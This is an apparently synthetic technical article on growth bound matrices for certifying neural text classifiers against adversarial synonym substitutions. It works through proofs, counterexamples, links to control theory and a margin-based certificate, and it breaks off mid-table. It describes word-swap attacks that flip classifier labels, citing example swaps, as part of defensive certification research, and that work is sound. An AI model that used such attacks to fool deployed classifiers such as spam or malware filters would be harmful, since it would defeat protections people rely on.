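# Growth bound matrices: certifying text classifiers against word substitutions by bounding their input gradients

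## Word substitutions and what it means to certify against them

A text classifier sorts texts into fixed categories. For example, it might label a film review positive or negative, or assign a question to one of ten topics. Most text classifiers are now neural networks, and swapping a few words for near-synonyms can often change the label that many of them give, even though a human reader would think the meaning was the same. This is a security problem when people have a reason to deceive the classifier. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) give spam filtering and malware detection as examples in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*.

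A growth bound matrix is a table of upper limits on how fast each output of a network can change as each number in its input changes. If the limits are low enough, they prove that no permitted word substitution can change the label. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, July 2025) proposed the matrix for text classifiers. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, June 2026) added limits on second derivatives.

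### From words to a label

The network first looks up an embedding for each word, a vector of real numbers that represents the word inside the model. For most of their models, Bouri and Saoud use GloVe, a published set of vectors derived from counts of which words occur near each other. Each vector has 300 coordinates, so a 200-word review enters the network as 60,000 numbers. The middle layers condense these into a much shorter list of numbers, called features. Their LSTM, a network that reads the text word by word (here in both directions), produces 64 features per direction. A final linear layer, the classification head, then computes one score per class, called a logit. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit.

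Software usually reports probabilities instead of logits. It computes them with softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Softmax doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the margin decides the label. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival class, and the label stays the same as long as the margin over every rival is above zero. With only two classes, a predicted class of probability p has a margin of ln(p / (1 − p)).

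Bouri and Saoud show two film reviews that a classifier labels correctly until an attack replaces a few words with synonyms. One review praises a comedy about funeral directors in a Welsh village, and the classifier labels it positive with a probability of 71.06%. The attack changes five of roughly 135 words: "belated" becomes "overdue", "laughs" becomes "laughing", "wait" becomes "waiting", "congratulations" becomes "felicitations", and one of the two uses of "funeral" becomes "funerary". The classifier then labels the review negative with a probability of 50.75%. "Worth the waiting" is poor English, but the altered review is still clearly positive to a human reader.

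If these percentages come from a softmax over two logits, the positive logit was 0.90 higher than the negative one before the swaps and 0.03 lower after them. The second review started at 93.00% positive, a margin of 2.59, but ended at 58.14% negative after swaps such as "astonishing" for "incredible" and "proficient" for "masterful". High confidence on the original text is poor evidence of robustness, and not only in the printed examples. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that in 92% of the reviews where an attack fooled a normally trained network, the network had given the correct class a probability above 70% before the attack.

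### The substitution set

To prove anything about synonym swaps one must first fix which swaps count. Bouri and Saoud do this by distance. For a word w, the set S(w) contains the k words nearest to w in embedding space, provided they lie within a Euclidean distance d of it. The experiments use k = 8 and d = 0.5. The substitution set of a text x = ⟨w₁, …, wₙ⟩ is then

A(x) = { ⟨w′₁, …, w′ₙ⟩ : w′ᵢ ∈ S(wᵢ) ∪ {wᵢ} for every i }.

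Each word can stay the same or be replaced by one of at most eight neighbours, independently of the other words. The text keeps its length, so the set does not include insertions, deletions or free paraphrases.

Nearness is a proxy for sameness of meaning, and how well it works depends on the vectors. Jia and colleagues, whose settings Bouri and Saoud say they follow, took neighbours from a separate set of vectors in which antonyms lie far apart. At test time they also used a language model to filter out nonsensical substitutions. Bouri and Saoud instead measure distance in GloVe, which places words that appear in similar contexts close together. Antonyms appear in similar contexts, so a substitution set built this way may include words that should change the label.

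The choices at different positions multiply. With eight neighbours for each of 200 words, the set holds 9²⁰⁰ texts, about 7 × 10¹⁹⁰, and a machine classifying a billion texts a second would need some 10¹⁷⁴ years to check them all. Two hundred words is an ordinary length for IMDB, the collection of film reviews on which most of this work relies. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, give an average of 230.8 words. Many words have fewer than eight neighbours, or none, so real sets tend to be smaller. Dong and colleagues put the average for an IMDB review at 6¹⁰⁸ texts, roughly 10⁸⁴, while Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Even the smallest of these figures is far too large for checking every text.

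Limiting the number of swaps makes it only a little easier to check them all. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tried every way of changing up to three words in IMDB reviews, with the language model BERT as the classifier. The check took an average of 6,448 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) for each review that passed. They give no result for four words because the check took too long, and the attack on the funeral directors review changed five.

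### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Nobody can test every text, so an attack searches for one that changes the classifier's label, typically by trying word swaps that lower the score of the correct class. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running the classifier on that text. But a failed attack doesn't show that no such text exists, because it leaves nearly all of the possible texts untried.

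Yang and colleagues show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. They ran three attacks on the same 1,000 IMDB reviews, all of which BERT had labelled correctly, and gave each attack the same candidate words. The first attack changed BERT's label for 714 reviews, the second for 871 and the third for 899. Of the 286 reviews that survived the first attack, at least 185 did not survive the third. The 101 that survived the third may be robust, or another attack may be able to change their labels.

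Random testing is even more misleading. The same researchers drew 5,000 random variants of each review, with up to a quarter of the words changed. They estimate that BERT keeps the correct label on more than nine in ten variants for 90.66% of the reviews. Yet their best attack succeeded on 89.9% of the reviews they tried it on. Most reviews have harmful variants, but these make up a small share of the substitution set, so random sampling is a poor way to find them.

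### Certificates and the two accuracies

A certificate is a proof that a classifier f gives every text in the substitution set A(x) the same label as the original text x. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x). *SAFER* (2020), which presents one certification method, points out that checking this requires examining every text in A(x) unless some additional structure is available. Certification methods differ in the structure they use.

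The crudest method is to give all neighbouring words the same embedding. A swap then leaves the network's input unchanged, so every prediction is automatically certified. But each word's neighbours have other neighbours, which must share the embedding too. When Jia and colleagues followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 words ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Dong and colleagues report that a classifier with grouped words reaches 71.3% accuracy on IMDB, with or without an attack. Their own defence, which provides no certificates, reaches 82.5% on the original texts and 79.0% under attack. A classifier that labelled every review positive would have a certificate for every text, so a useful measure has to count correctness as well.

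*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) defines certified accuracy as the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate. Attack accuracy is the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly under one particular attack.

What one would like to know is the worst-case accuracy, the share of test texts for which the model labels every member of the substitution set correctly. Direct computation would again mean going through the whole set. But the definitions fix where it lies. Take a text that counts towards certified accuracy: its label is correct, and a proof rules out any change, so it counts towards worst-case accuracy too. Now take a text that counts towards worst-case accuracy. It has no harmful variant, every attack on it must fail, and so it counts towards attack accuracy.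 Hence

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

The first gap consists of robust texts that the proof method was too weak to certify, and the second of vulnerable texts that the attack failed to break. Jia and colleagues measured both ends on 1,000 IMDB reviews for a convolutional network, which reads short runs of neighbouring words. They computed the certificates by interval bound propagation, which pushes lower and upper limits on the input through the network layer by layer.

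| How they trained the network | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random synonym swaps added to the data | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To keep the provable worst-case loss small | 74.2% | 75.0% |

In the last row, the worst-case accuracy on these reviews is known to within 0.8 percentage points. In the middle row, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure, or tighter limits might raise the lower one, but we can't tell which from these two numbers alone.

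The ordering holds only if the attack stays inside the substitution set and both figures refer to the same test texts. An attack with its own list of synonyms can find misclassified texts that the certificate doesn't cover, and so push attack accuracy below the worst case for the set. Bouri and colleagues compute attack accuracy only over texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, which can lift it above the accuracy on unaltered texts.

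The introduction to Bouri and Saoud's paper reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but the results give the same number as accuracy under one attack. By the definitions above, it is an attack accuracy, which is at best an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, whereas a certified accuracy would be a lower bound.

### Derivatives

Growth bounds work because word substitutions move a text only a limited distance in embedding space. For a 200-word review x, every text in A(x) is a point in the same 60,000-dimensional space as x. Each swap moves one word's vector by at most 0.5, so even 200 swaps move the text by at most 0.5 × √200, or about 7.1. A bound on how fast the logits can change between x and these points therefore limits how much the logits change in total, for all 9²⁰⁰ texts at once.

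A partial derivative measures how fast an output changes when one input coordinate changes and the others stay fixed. Suppose a toy classifier has two input coordinates, a and b, and two logits, F₁ = a² + 3b and F₂ = ab. When only a changes, F₁ changes at the rate 2a and F₂ at the rate b. When only b changes, F₁ changes at the rate 3 and F₂ at the rate a. The Jacobian is the matrix of these partial derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input.

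| | with respect to a | with respect to b |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 2a | 3 |
| F₂ | b | a |

At a = 1 and b = 2, the logits are 7 and 2, and the first row of the Jacobian is 2 and 3. Raising a by 0.1 should therefore raise F₁ by about 0.2, and the true increase is 0.21. This kind of estimate is less accurate for a large step. If a rises from 1 to 3, the estimate for F₁ is 7 + 2 × 2 = 11, but the true value is 15 because its derivative with respect to a grows from 2 to 6 over the step.

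The Jacobian describes the model's derivatives at a single input, and swapping words changes the input. A guarantee therefore requires upper bounds on the derivatives that hold at the original text, at all of its variants and at every point in between. A growth bound matrix is a table of these bounds. For a 200-word review, a matrix covering the whole model, from the embeddings to two logits, would have 120,000 entries.

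## The growth bound matrix and the inequality it gives

### The definition

Let F be a function that takes n input numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) from a domain X and returns m outputs F₁, …, Fₘ. Bouri and Saoud call an m × n matrix M a growth bound matrix for F if

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ(x)| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every output i, every input coordinate j and every x in X.

The bars mean absolute value, so Mᵢⱼ limits how steeply output i can rise or fall along coordinate j. F can be a single layer, one step of an LSTM or a whole model from embeddings to logits. The matrix limits only how the chosen function's outputs change. Bouri and colleagues kept this definition in their 2026 extension.

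For the toy classifier with F₁ = a² + 3b and F₂ = ab, suppose the domain is the rectangle where a lies between 1 and 3 and b lies between 1 and 2. Taking the largest value of each partial derivative on this rectangle gives the matrix

| | with respect to a | with respect to b |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 6 | 3 |
| F₂ | 2 | 3 |

Any matrix with larger entries is also a growth bound matrix, so overestimating the derivatives still gives a valid matrix, though a less useful one. Underestimating them makes the matrix invalid. Some functions have no growth bound matrix on a large domain. For example, if a can be any real number, F₁ has none, because its derivative with respect to a is 2a, which has no upper limit.

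### Proposition 1 and its proof

Suppose x and x′ = x + δ both lie in X. Proposition 1 of Bouri and Saoud's paper is the inequality

Fᵢ(x) − Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| ≤ Fᵢ(x′) ≤ Fᵢ(x) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

Output i can change by at most the sum, over all coordinates, of the size of each coordinate's shift times the matching entry in row i of the matrix. If F computes the logits and this total is too small to bring the margin down to zero, the label can't change. Coordinates that stay the same add nothing to the total. The attack on the funeral directors review changed only five words, so at most 1,500 of about 40,500 coordinates contribute.

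The proof follows output i along the straight line from x to x′. After a fraction t of the way, the input is x + tδ and the output is g(t) = Fᵢ(x + tδ), so g(0) = Fᵢ(x) and g(1) = Fᵢ(x′). By the mean value theorem, a differentiable function has, at some point between two ends, a slope equal to its average slope between them. Here the average slope is g(1) − g(0), because t runs over an interval of length 1. So there is a t* between 0 and 1 with

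g(1) − g(0) = g′(t*).

As t increases, coordinate j changes at the rate δⱼ. By the chain rule, g′(t) is then the sum over j of ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ(x + tδ) times δⱼ. Writing c for the point x + t*δ gives

Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ(c) · δⱼ.

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and each derivative at c is at most Mᵢⱼ in size. Therefore

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ |∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ(c)| · |δⱼ| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

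The bound M holds on the whole domain, so there is no need to find c, and it does not matter that c usually differs from one output to the next.

### How much the inequality gives away

In the toy classifier, moving the input from (a, b) = (1, 2) to (3, 1) gives δ = (2, −1). F₁ rises from 7 to 12, a change of 5, which is within the inequality's bound of 6 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 15. F₂ rises from 2 to 3, a change of 1, and its bound is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7.

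For F₁ the point c is the midpoint (2, 1.5). The derivatives there are 4 and 3, so the change in F₁ is 4 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 5. The bound is 10 higher. Of that gap, 4 comes from using the slope 6, which F₁ reaches only at a = 3, instead of the slope 4 at c. The other 6 comes from ignoring signs, because the fall in b lowers F₁ by 3 but the bound includes it as an increase of 3.

Signed limits on the derivatives would recover part of this. On the rectangle, 2a lies between 2 and 6, so for this shift the change in F₁ must lie between 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 and 6 × 2 − 3 = 9. For the LSTM, Bouri and Saoud compute a lower and an upper limit on each derivative, but they keep only the larger of the two absolute values. Dropping the signs loosens the bound only slightly if it has to cover shifts in every direction. For a linear function, whose derivatives are constant, some shift of the given size in each coordinate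 reaches the bound exactly. But a word has only a few neighbours, in known directions, so signed limits could give a tighter bound for them.

### The points between two texts

The proof evaluates the derivatives at a point c on the line segment between x and x′. Bouri and Saoud assume that c is in X but don't require X to contain this segment, and the proposition is false without that requirement.

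As a counterexample, take a model with one input coordinate, where one word is at 0 and its neighbour is at 0.5. Between them, the output is F(x) = 12x² − 16x³. The derivative is 24x(1 − 2x), which is zero at both words. If X contains only these two points, the 1 × 1 matrix with entry 0 meets the definition, and Proposition 1 then implies that swapping the words leaves the output unchanged. But the output rises from 0 to 1, because the slope is positive between the words, where it reaches 3. If X is the whole interval from 0 to 0.5, the entry has to be at least 3, and the inequality with entry 3 allows a change of up to 1.5.

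The missing condition is that X is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), explicitly assumes a convex domain in a closely related result, so that the points supplied by the mean value theorem stay inside the domain.

A substitution set consists of separate points, one for each text, so it is not convex. For example, the vector halfway between "belated" and "overdue" is not the embedding of any word in the text or its variants. In the smallest convex domain that contains all the variants, each word's vector can be any weighted average of the vectors of the original word and its neighbours, independently of the other positions. Dong and colleagues defend the model by training it on attacks inside this region. A box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate,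 is also convex and is easier to compute with, but it contains still more points that correspond to no text.

Because of these extra points, the bound may be too large to certify a text that is in fact safe. A model may label every text in the substitution set correctly and still have a large gradient at some point in between, and the matrix has to bound that gradient too.

The domains that Bouri and Saoud use are all convex, so the gap in the statement doesn't affect them. For the convolutional network and for S4, a model that reads text through a linear recurrence, X is the set of all real inputs. For the LSTM, X is a box that limits the current word's embedding, the hidden state and the cell state. The last two are lists of numbers that the LSTM carries from one word to the next.

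### Kinks

The mean value theorem also requires the function to have a derivative at every point strictly between the two ends. The LSTM meets this condition because it is built from smooth functions. The convolutional network does not, because it uses ReLU and max-pooling, which have kinks where the derivative does not exist. ReLU, the function max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink at z = 0. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of the values that a filter produces at different places in the text, and it has a kink wherever two places tie for the largest value.

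The conclusion of the mean value theorem fails even for a single ReLU. Between −1 and 1, the function max(0, x) rises from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1/2, but its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and never 1/2. The proof of Proposition 1 therefore fails for this function, but its conclusion still holds, since the largest slope is 1 and the change of 1 is less than the bound of 1 × 2.

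A point chosen at random almost never lies on a kink, but the line from x to x′ can consist entirely of kinks. This happens for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂. Even in one dimension, a bound on the slope that holds almost everywhere doesn't limit how much a continuous function can change. The Cantor function is continuous and has slope zero almost everywhere, yet it climbs from 0 to 1.

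Lipschitz continuity rules out cases like the Cantor function. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than some constant K times the change in its input. Linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling are all Lipschitz. A network built from them is also Lipschitz, because the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, as Luo and colleagues prove.

In 1975, the mathematician Frank Clarke introduced a substitute for the gradient for Lipschitz functions, called the generalised gradient. At a point c, it is the set of all limits of the function's gradients along sequences of points that approach c and at which the function has a gradient, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 (from the left) and 1 (from the right), so the generalised gradient contains every number from 0 to 1. For max(x₁, x₂) at a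 tie, the limits are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it contains every pair (s, 1 − s) with s from 0 to 1.

Lebourg's mean value theorem then takes the place of the ordinary one. If Fᵢ is Lipschitz around the line from x to x′, there is a point c strictly between them and a vector g in the generalised gradient at c with

Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ δⱼ.

For ReLU between −1 and 1, this works with c = 0 and g = 1/2, since 1/2 × 2 = 1. For max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal, any pair (s, 1 − s) gives s + (1 − s) = 1, which is the correct change.

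The definition of the matrix must now require the bound to hold at every point of X where the derivative exists. Coordinate j of every ordinary gradient of Fᵢ near c then lies between −Mᵢⱼ and Mᵢⱼ. Limits of these values, and weighted averages of those limits, lie in the same range, so |gⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ and the rest of the proof of Proposition 1 works as before. This argument requires points near c to lie in X, which they certainly do when X contains all real inputs, as it does for the convolutional network.

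Luo and colleagues give the definition for convex functions. This covers each max-pooled ReLU feature, because the maximum of several linear expressions and zero is convex. A logit may not be convex, because it can subtract one feature from another, but Clarke's definition and Lebourg's theorem apply to all Lipschitz functions.

### All inputs or one small box

A matrix that holds for all real inputs can be used for every text. For the convolutional network, it depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once and reused for every review. However, it must also cover inputs that are unlike any text, which can make its entries much too large.

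Tanh, a smooth function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, shows the difference between global and local bounds. Its slope is 1 at zero and falls towards zero on both sides. A bound for all inputs must therefore use a slope of 1, which allows a change of 0.5 when the input moves from 2 to 2.5. Between 2 and 2.5, the slope is at most 0.071, so the local bound is 0.035, about 14 times tighter. The true change is 0.023. The improvement can be even greater for ReLU, whose local bound is zero if its input stays negative throughout the interval.

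*Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) computes local bounds of this kind for neural networks that solve differential equations. It starts from the size of the derivative at the centre of a small ball and adds an allowance, computed layer by layer, for how much the derivative can change inside the ball. For a² around a = 1 with radius 0.1, the derivative at the centre is 2 and the allowance is 0.2, so the bound is 2.2, compared with an entry of 6 on the rectangle used earlier.

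The box has to contain all the variants of a text. No neighbour is more than 0.5 away from the original word, so a box that extends 0.5 in both directions along every coordinate is large enough. In 300 dimensions, however, the corners of this box are 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7, away from the original word, which is about 17 times the maximum distance of a neighbour. A tighter box uses the smallest and largest value that each coordinate takes among the word and its neighbours. With either box, the matrix is valid only for the variants of one text, so each text needs its own calculation.

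Control engineers face the same choice. *Hierarchical decomposition of LTL synthesis problem for nonlinear control systems* (Meyer and Dimarogonas, 2017) models a robot that drives at speed v with heading θ. Its velocity along the two axes changes with the heading at the rates −v sin θ and v cos θ. If θ can be any angle, both rates range from −v to v. Meyer and Dimarogonas found these limits too conservative, so they work out which headings the robot can have during one short control period and bound the rates over only those headings. For instance, if the heading stays between 0 and 0.2 radians, the first rate stays between about −0.2v and 0.

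The calculation that Bouri and Saoud propose can't bound the LSTM's derivative over all real inputs. It bounds the derivative term by term, and one term contains the previous cell state as a factor, so that term is unbounded unless the cell state is bounded.

### The matrix and the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant is a single number, while a growth bound matrix has an entry for each pair of output and input. For example, F = 10x₁ + 0.1x₂ has the matrix (10, 0.1). If x₂ changes by 1 and x₁ stays fixed, the matrix bounds the change in F by 0.1, which is exactly how much F changes. A Lipschitz constant must cover the steepest direction, so it is at least 10, and so is the bound it gives for the same shift.

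A Lipschitz constant also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Luo and colleagues define a separate constant for each pair of input and output norms. Three common norms for the input are the sum of the absolute coordinates (the 1-norm), the Euclidean length (the 2-norm) and the largest absolute coordinate (the infinity norm).

In an appendix, Bouri and Saoud claim that the largest entry of M is a Lipschitz constant of F, and their proof uses the infinity norm. The function F = x₁ + x₂ is a counterexample. Both of its derivatives are 1, so its matrix is (1, 1) and the largest entry is 1. A shift of (1, 1) has size 1 in the infinity norm but changes F by 2, while a Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow a change of at most 1.

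The error is in a step that bounds the sum Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ by the largest |gⱼ| times the largest |δⱼ|. This would be right if the sum had a single term. With many terms the small changes add up, and one of the two factors has to be a sum. Proposition 1 gives the correct versions:

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| ≤ (maxⱼ Mᵢⱼ) · Σⱼ |δⱼ|

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| ≤ (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ) · maxⱼ |δⱼ|

So the largest entry is a Lipschitz constant for input changes measured in the 1-norm. For the infinity norm, the constant is the largest row sum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar result for the Euclidean norm. In all three cases, the size of the output change means the largest change in any single output.

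| Measure of the input change | Lipschitz constant from the matrix | Value for F = x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute coordinates | Largest entry | 1 |
| Euclidean length | Largest Euclidean length of a row | 1.41 |
| Largest absolute coordinate | Largest row sum | 2 |

The mistake would matter a great deal in 300 dimensions. Suppose a word swap covers a distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the 300 coordinates, so each moves by about 0.029. If every entry in the row is 1, the mistaken rule limits the output change to 0.029. The correct limit is 300 times as large, about 8.7, and a linear function with all weights equal to 1 reaches it when all coordinates move in the same direction. A certificate based on the mistaken rule could be false. Neither Proposition 1 nor the training penalty, which adds up all the entries of M, relies on the claim.

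Bouri and Saoud also argue that the matrix allows tighter bounds than a Lipschitz constant. This is true of the constants in the table, because they all come from loosening Proposition 1, but not of every Lipschitz constant. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) obtains its constants without a table of derivatives. It multiplies the operator norms of the weight matrices across the layers, where a matrix's operator norm is the most it can stretch any vector.

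An operator norm takes account of signs, so it sometimes gives a tighter bound. For example, a layer with outputs (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 doesn't stretch any vector, so its operator norm is 1. The shift (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the output can move by a length of at most 1.41. Every entry of the growth bound matrix is 0.71, which allows each output to change by 1.41 and the two together to move by a length of 2. The shift actually changes the first output by 1.41 and leaves the second unchanged. The matrix gives a looser bound because it ignores signs and bounds each output separately, even though the two can't reach their limits together.

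### Growth bounds in control theory

The term "growth bound" was used in control theory before it was used for text. There it limits how far apart two copies of a system can drift if they start from slightly different states. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) uses growth bounds to design controllers that provably meet a specification, such as making a vehicle in a maze travel back and forth between two target regions forever without hitting an obstacle.

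The state x of such a system, for instance a vehicle's position and heading, changes at the rate f(x, u) plus a disturbance, where u is a control input held constant for a short time τ. To turn the design into a finite problem, Reissig and colleagues divide the states into boxes and ask which boxes the system can reach from each box during that time. They can't simulate every starting state because each box contains infinitely many.

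They solve this with one simulation and one bound. Suppose a box has centre c and extends by rᵢ on either side of it along each coordinate i. The simulation starts at c, runs for time τ without disturbance and ends at a point p. A growth bound β turns the list r = (r₁, …, rₙ) into a list r′ = β(r, u) such that any trajectory starting within r of c ends within r′ of p, in each coordinate separately. So the box around p that extends by r′ contains every state the system can reach from the original box. It may also contain states the system can't reach, which can make the design harder but can't make it unsafe.

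Theorem VIII.5 in their paper gives a formula for β. It requires a square matrix L with

Lᵢⱼ ≥ ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ if i = j, and Lᵢⱼ ≥ |∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ| if i ≠ j,

on a convex set that contains all the trajectories during the time τ. Then

β(r, u) = e^(Lτ) r + ∫₀^τ e^(Ls) w ds,

where w limits the disturbance in each coordinate and e^(Lτ) is the matrix exponential I + Lτ + (Lτ)²/2 + …. The exponential appears because the distance between two trajectories grows like compound interest: the further apart they are, the faster they can separate. The set has to be convex for the same reason as in Proposition 1, since the proof applies the mean value theorem on the line between two states.

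The entries on the diagonal have no absolute value, unlike those of a growth bound matrix for text. To see why, take two trajectories x and y without disturbance, and suppose that xᵢ is larger than yᵢ at some moment. Their distance in coordinate i is xᵢ − yᵢ, and it changes at the rate

fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y) = Σⱼ ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ(z) · (xⱼ − yⱼ)

for some z on the line between them. In the term with j = i, the factor xᵢ − yᵢ is positive. If the derivative is negative, this term really does pull the trajectories together, and the bound can take credit for it. In the other terms xⱼ − yⱼ may have either sign, so only the absolute value of the derivative is safe. If yᵢ is the larger one, the two trajectories swap roles and the argument is the same.

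The system with f(x) = −x shows how much this can matter. Every state decays towards zero, and the distance between two trajectories shrinks to 37% of its initial value after one unit of time. With L = −1 the theorem gives exactly this factor, e⁻¹ = 0.37. Taking the absolute value would give L = 1 and a factor of 2.72, so the bound would increase while the true distance shrinks. This effect is absent from Proposition 1 because a text classifier's logits are not later values of its input coordinates, so no entry of M describes how a coordinate acts on itself.

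In the vehicle example, each box extends by 0.1 in the two position coordinates and by π/35, about 0.09, in the heading. The only nonzero entries of L describe how the heading affects the two position coordinates, and both equal the vehicle's speed when it drives straight ahead. At a speed of 0.9 with τ = 0.3, the reach in each position coordinate grows from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.124, while the reach in the heading stays the same. A bound based on a single norm couldn't treat the coordinates separately.

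Reissig and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which each entry of L is the largest value over all control inputs. This bound was still correct, but the number of possible moves between boxes rose by 16%, from 37,266,181 to 43,288,873. The control problem became unsolvable because the bound was too loose to prove that any controller works.

When there is no disturbance, the state after time τ is a function of the starting state alone. Since e^(Lτ) limits how far apart two end states can be, it also limits the partial derivatives of this function, so it is a growth bound matrix in Bouri and Saoud's sense. The matrix L is not, because it limits rates of change at a single moment and can have negative entries.

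Computing L requires the system's equations. In *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) estimate the growth bound for systems with unknown equations from a finite number of observed trajectories. Their guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and the number of trajectories they need depends on a Lipschitz constant that they also have to estimate. A text classifier's weights are known, so one can calculate the bound without sampling.

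It isn't clear whether the text method descends from this work. Reissig and colleagues say their approach rests on "a matrix-valued Lipschitz inequality", a phrase that would also fit Proposition 1, and they cite two papers from 2012 that already used growth bounds. Neither Bouri and Saoud's paper nor the 2026 extension cites any of these three papers. The documented link to control theory is in one step of the LSTM calculation, where Bouri and Saoud adapt a result from a 2021 book by Meyer, Devonport and Arcak on enclosing the reachable states of uncertain systems in boxes.

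## From a bounded output to a guaranteed label

Proposition 1 limits how far each output of a network can move, but a label depends on the difference between two logits. The label can stay the same after a large movement if both logits rise together, or change after a tiny one if they were almost equal. Bouri and Saoud write that minimising M certifies that the original and the altered input "remain within the same class", but they don't give a condition on the margin between the logits that would establish this for a particular text.

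A certificate has to combine the features' growth bound matrix M with the weights of the classification head and the margin of the text, because a small M doesn't guarantee the label by itself. For example, dividing all of a network's features by ten and multiplying the head's weights by ten shrinks every entry of M to a tenth of its size, but every logit stays the same, so the same attacks succeed.

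### The margin test

Let F₁, …, Fₘ be the features and M a growth bound matrix for the map from the embeddings to these features. The head computes the logit of class k as the sum over i of w_ki · Fᵢ, plus a constant b_k. For a predicted class y and a rival k, the margin is therefore

Σᵢ (w_yi − w_ki) · Fᵢ(x) + b_y − b_k.

When the text changes from x to x′ = x + δ, the constants cancel and the margin changes by

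Σᵢ (w_yi − w_ki) · (Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)).

By Proposition 1, feature i changes by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|. In the worst case, every feature moves in the direction that hurts the predicted class. The margin can thus fall by at most

Σᵢ |w_yi − w_ki| · Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

If the margin over every rival label exceeds its limit, x′ has the same label as x. If this holds for every x′ in the substitution set, the text is certified. The matrix must be valid on a convex domain containing all the variants. It must also cover the whole computation from the embeddings to the features, so a matrix for one LSTM step is not enough.

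Subtracting before taking the absolute value gives a tighter bound on the margin. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead limits each logit separately, and requires the lowest possible logit of the predicted class to be at least as high as the highest possible logit of any other class. Suppose a feature has weight 3 in one logit and 2.9 in the other. When the feature changes by 1, the margin changes by only 0.1, but separate limits on the two logits would allow for a change of 5.9.

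The test has a well-known counterpart for Lipschitz constants, which *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) states as a lemma from earlier work. The label stays the same for every shift smaller than the margin divided by L, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two logits. If L is valid only within a distance R of the input, the shift must also be smaller than R. This safe distance is the same in every direction.

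### Finding the worst variant word by word

The limit is easier to use after a change in the order of summation. For each input coordinate j, define the combined sensitivity

sⱼ = Σᵢ |w_yi − w_ki| · Mᵢⱼ.

The limit is then Σⱼ sⱼ |δⱼ|. The coordinates come in blocks of 300, one block per word, so replacing a word adds an amount that depends only on that word and its substitute. This amount is the sum, over the word's 300 coordinates, of the size of each shift times that coordinate's sensitivity.

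The bounds on each substitution's effect add up, and each word's substitute can be chosen independently, so the largest total comes from taking the substitute with the largest bound at every position. For 200 words with eight synonyms each, this takes 200 × 8 = 1,600 bound evaluations, or 480,000 multiplications, instead of 9²⁰⁰ runs of the classifier. With ten classes there are nine rivals, each with its own sensitivities, so the number of evaluations rises to 14,400.

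The classifier itself can't be searched this way, because the effect of one word can depend on the others. For example, swapping "good" for "decent" may have a different effect after "not" than after "very". The limit avoids this problem because the same M bounds the slopes for every combination of words.

A cap on the number of changed words is also easy to include. If an attacker may change at most r words, only the r largest per-position bounds count. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) limits its attack to 20% of the words in a film review, so for a 200-word review one would add up the 40 largest bounds.

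Computing certificates can be much faster than running an attack. Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which also avoids running the classifier on each variant, to compute certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues took over three hours on the same reviews.

### A worked certificate

Suppose a text has two words, and each word's embedding has two coordinates. At both positions, the combined sensitivities of these coordinates are 0.2 and 0.5. The first word has two synonyms and the second has one.

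| Substitution | Shift in the embedding | Cost |
|---|---|---|
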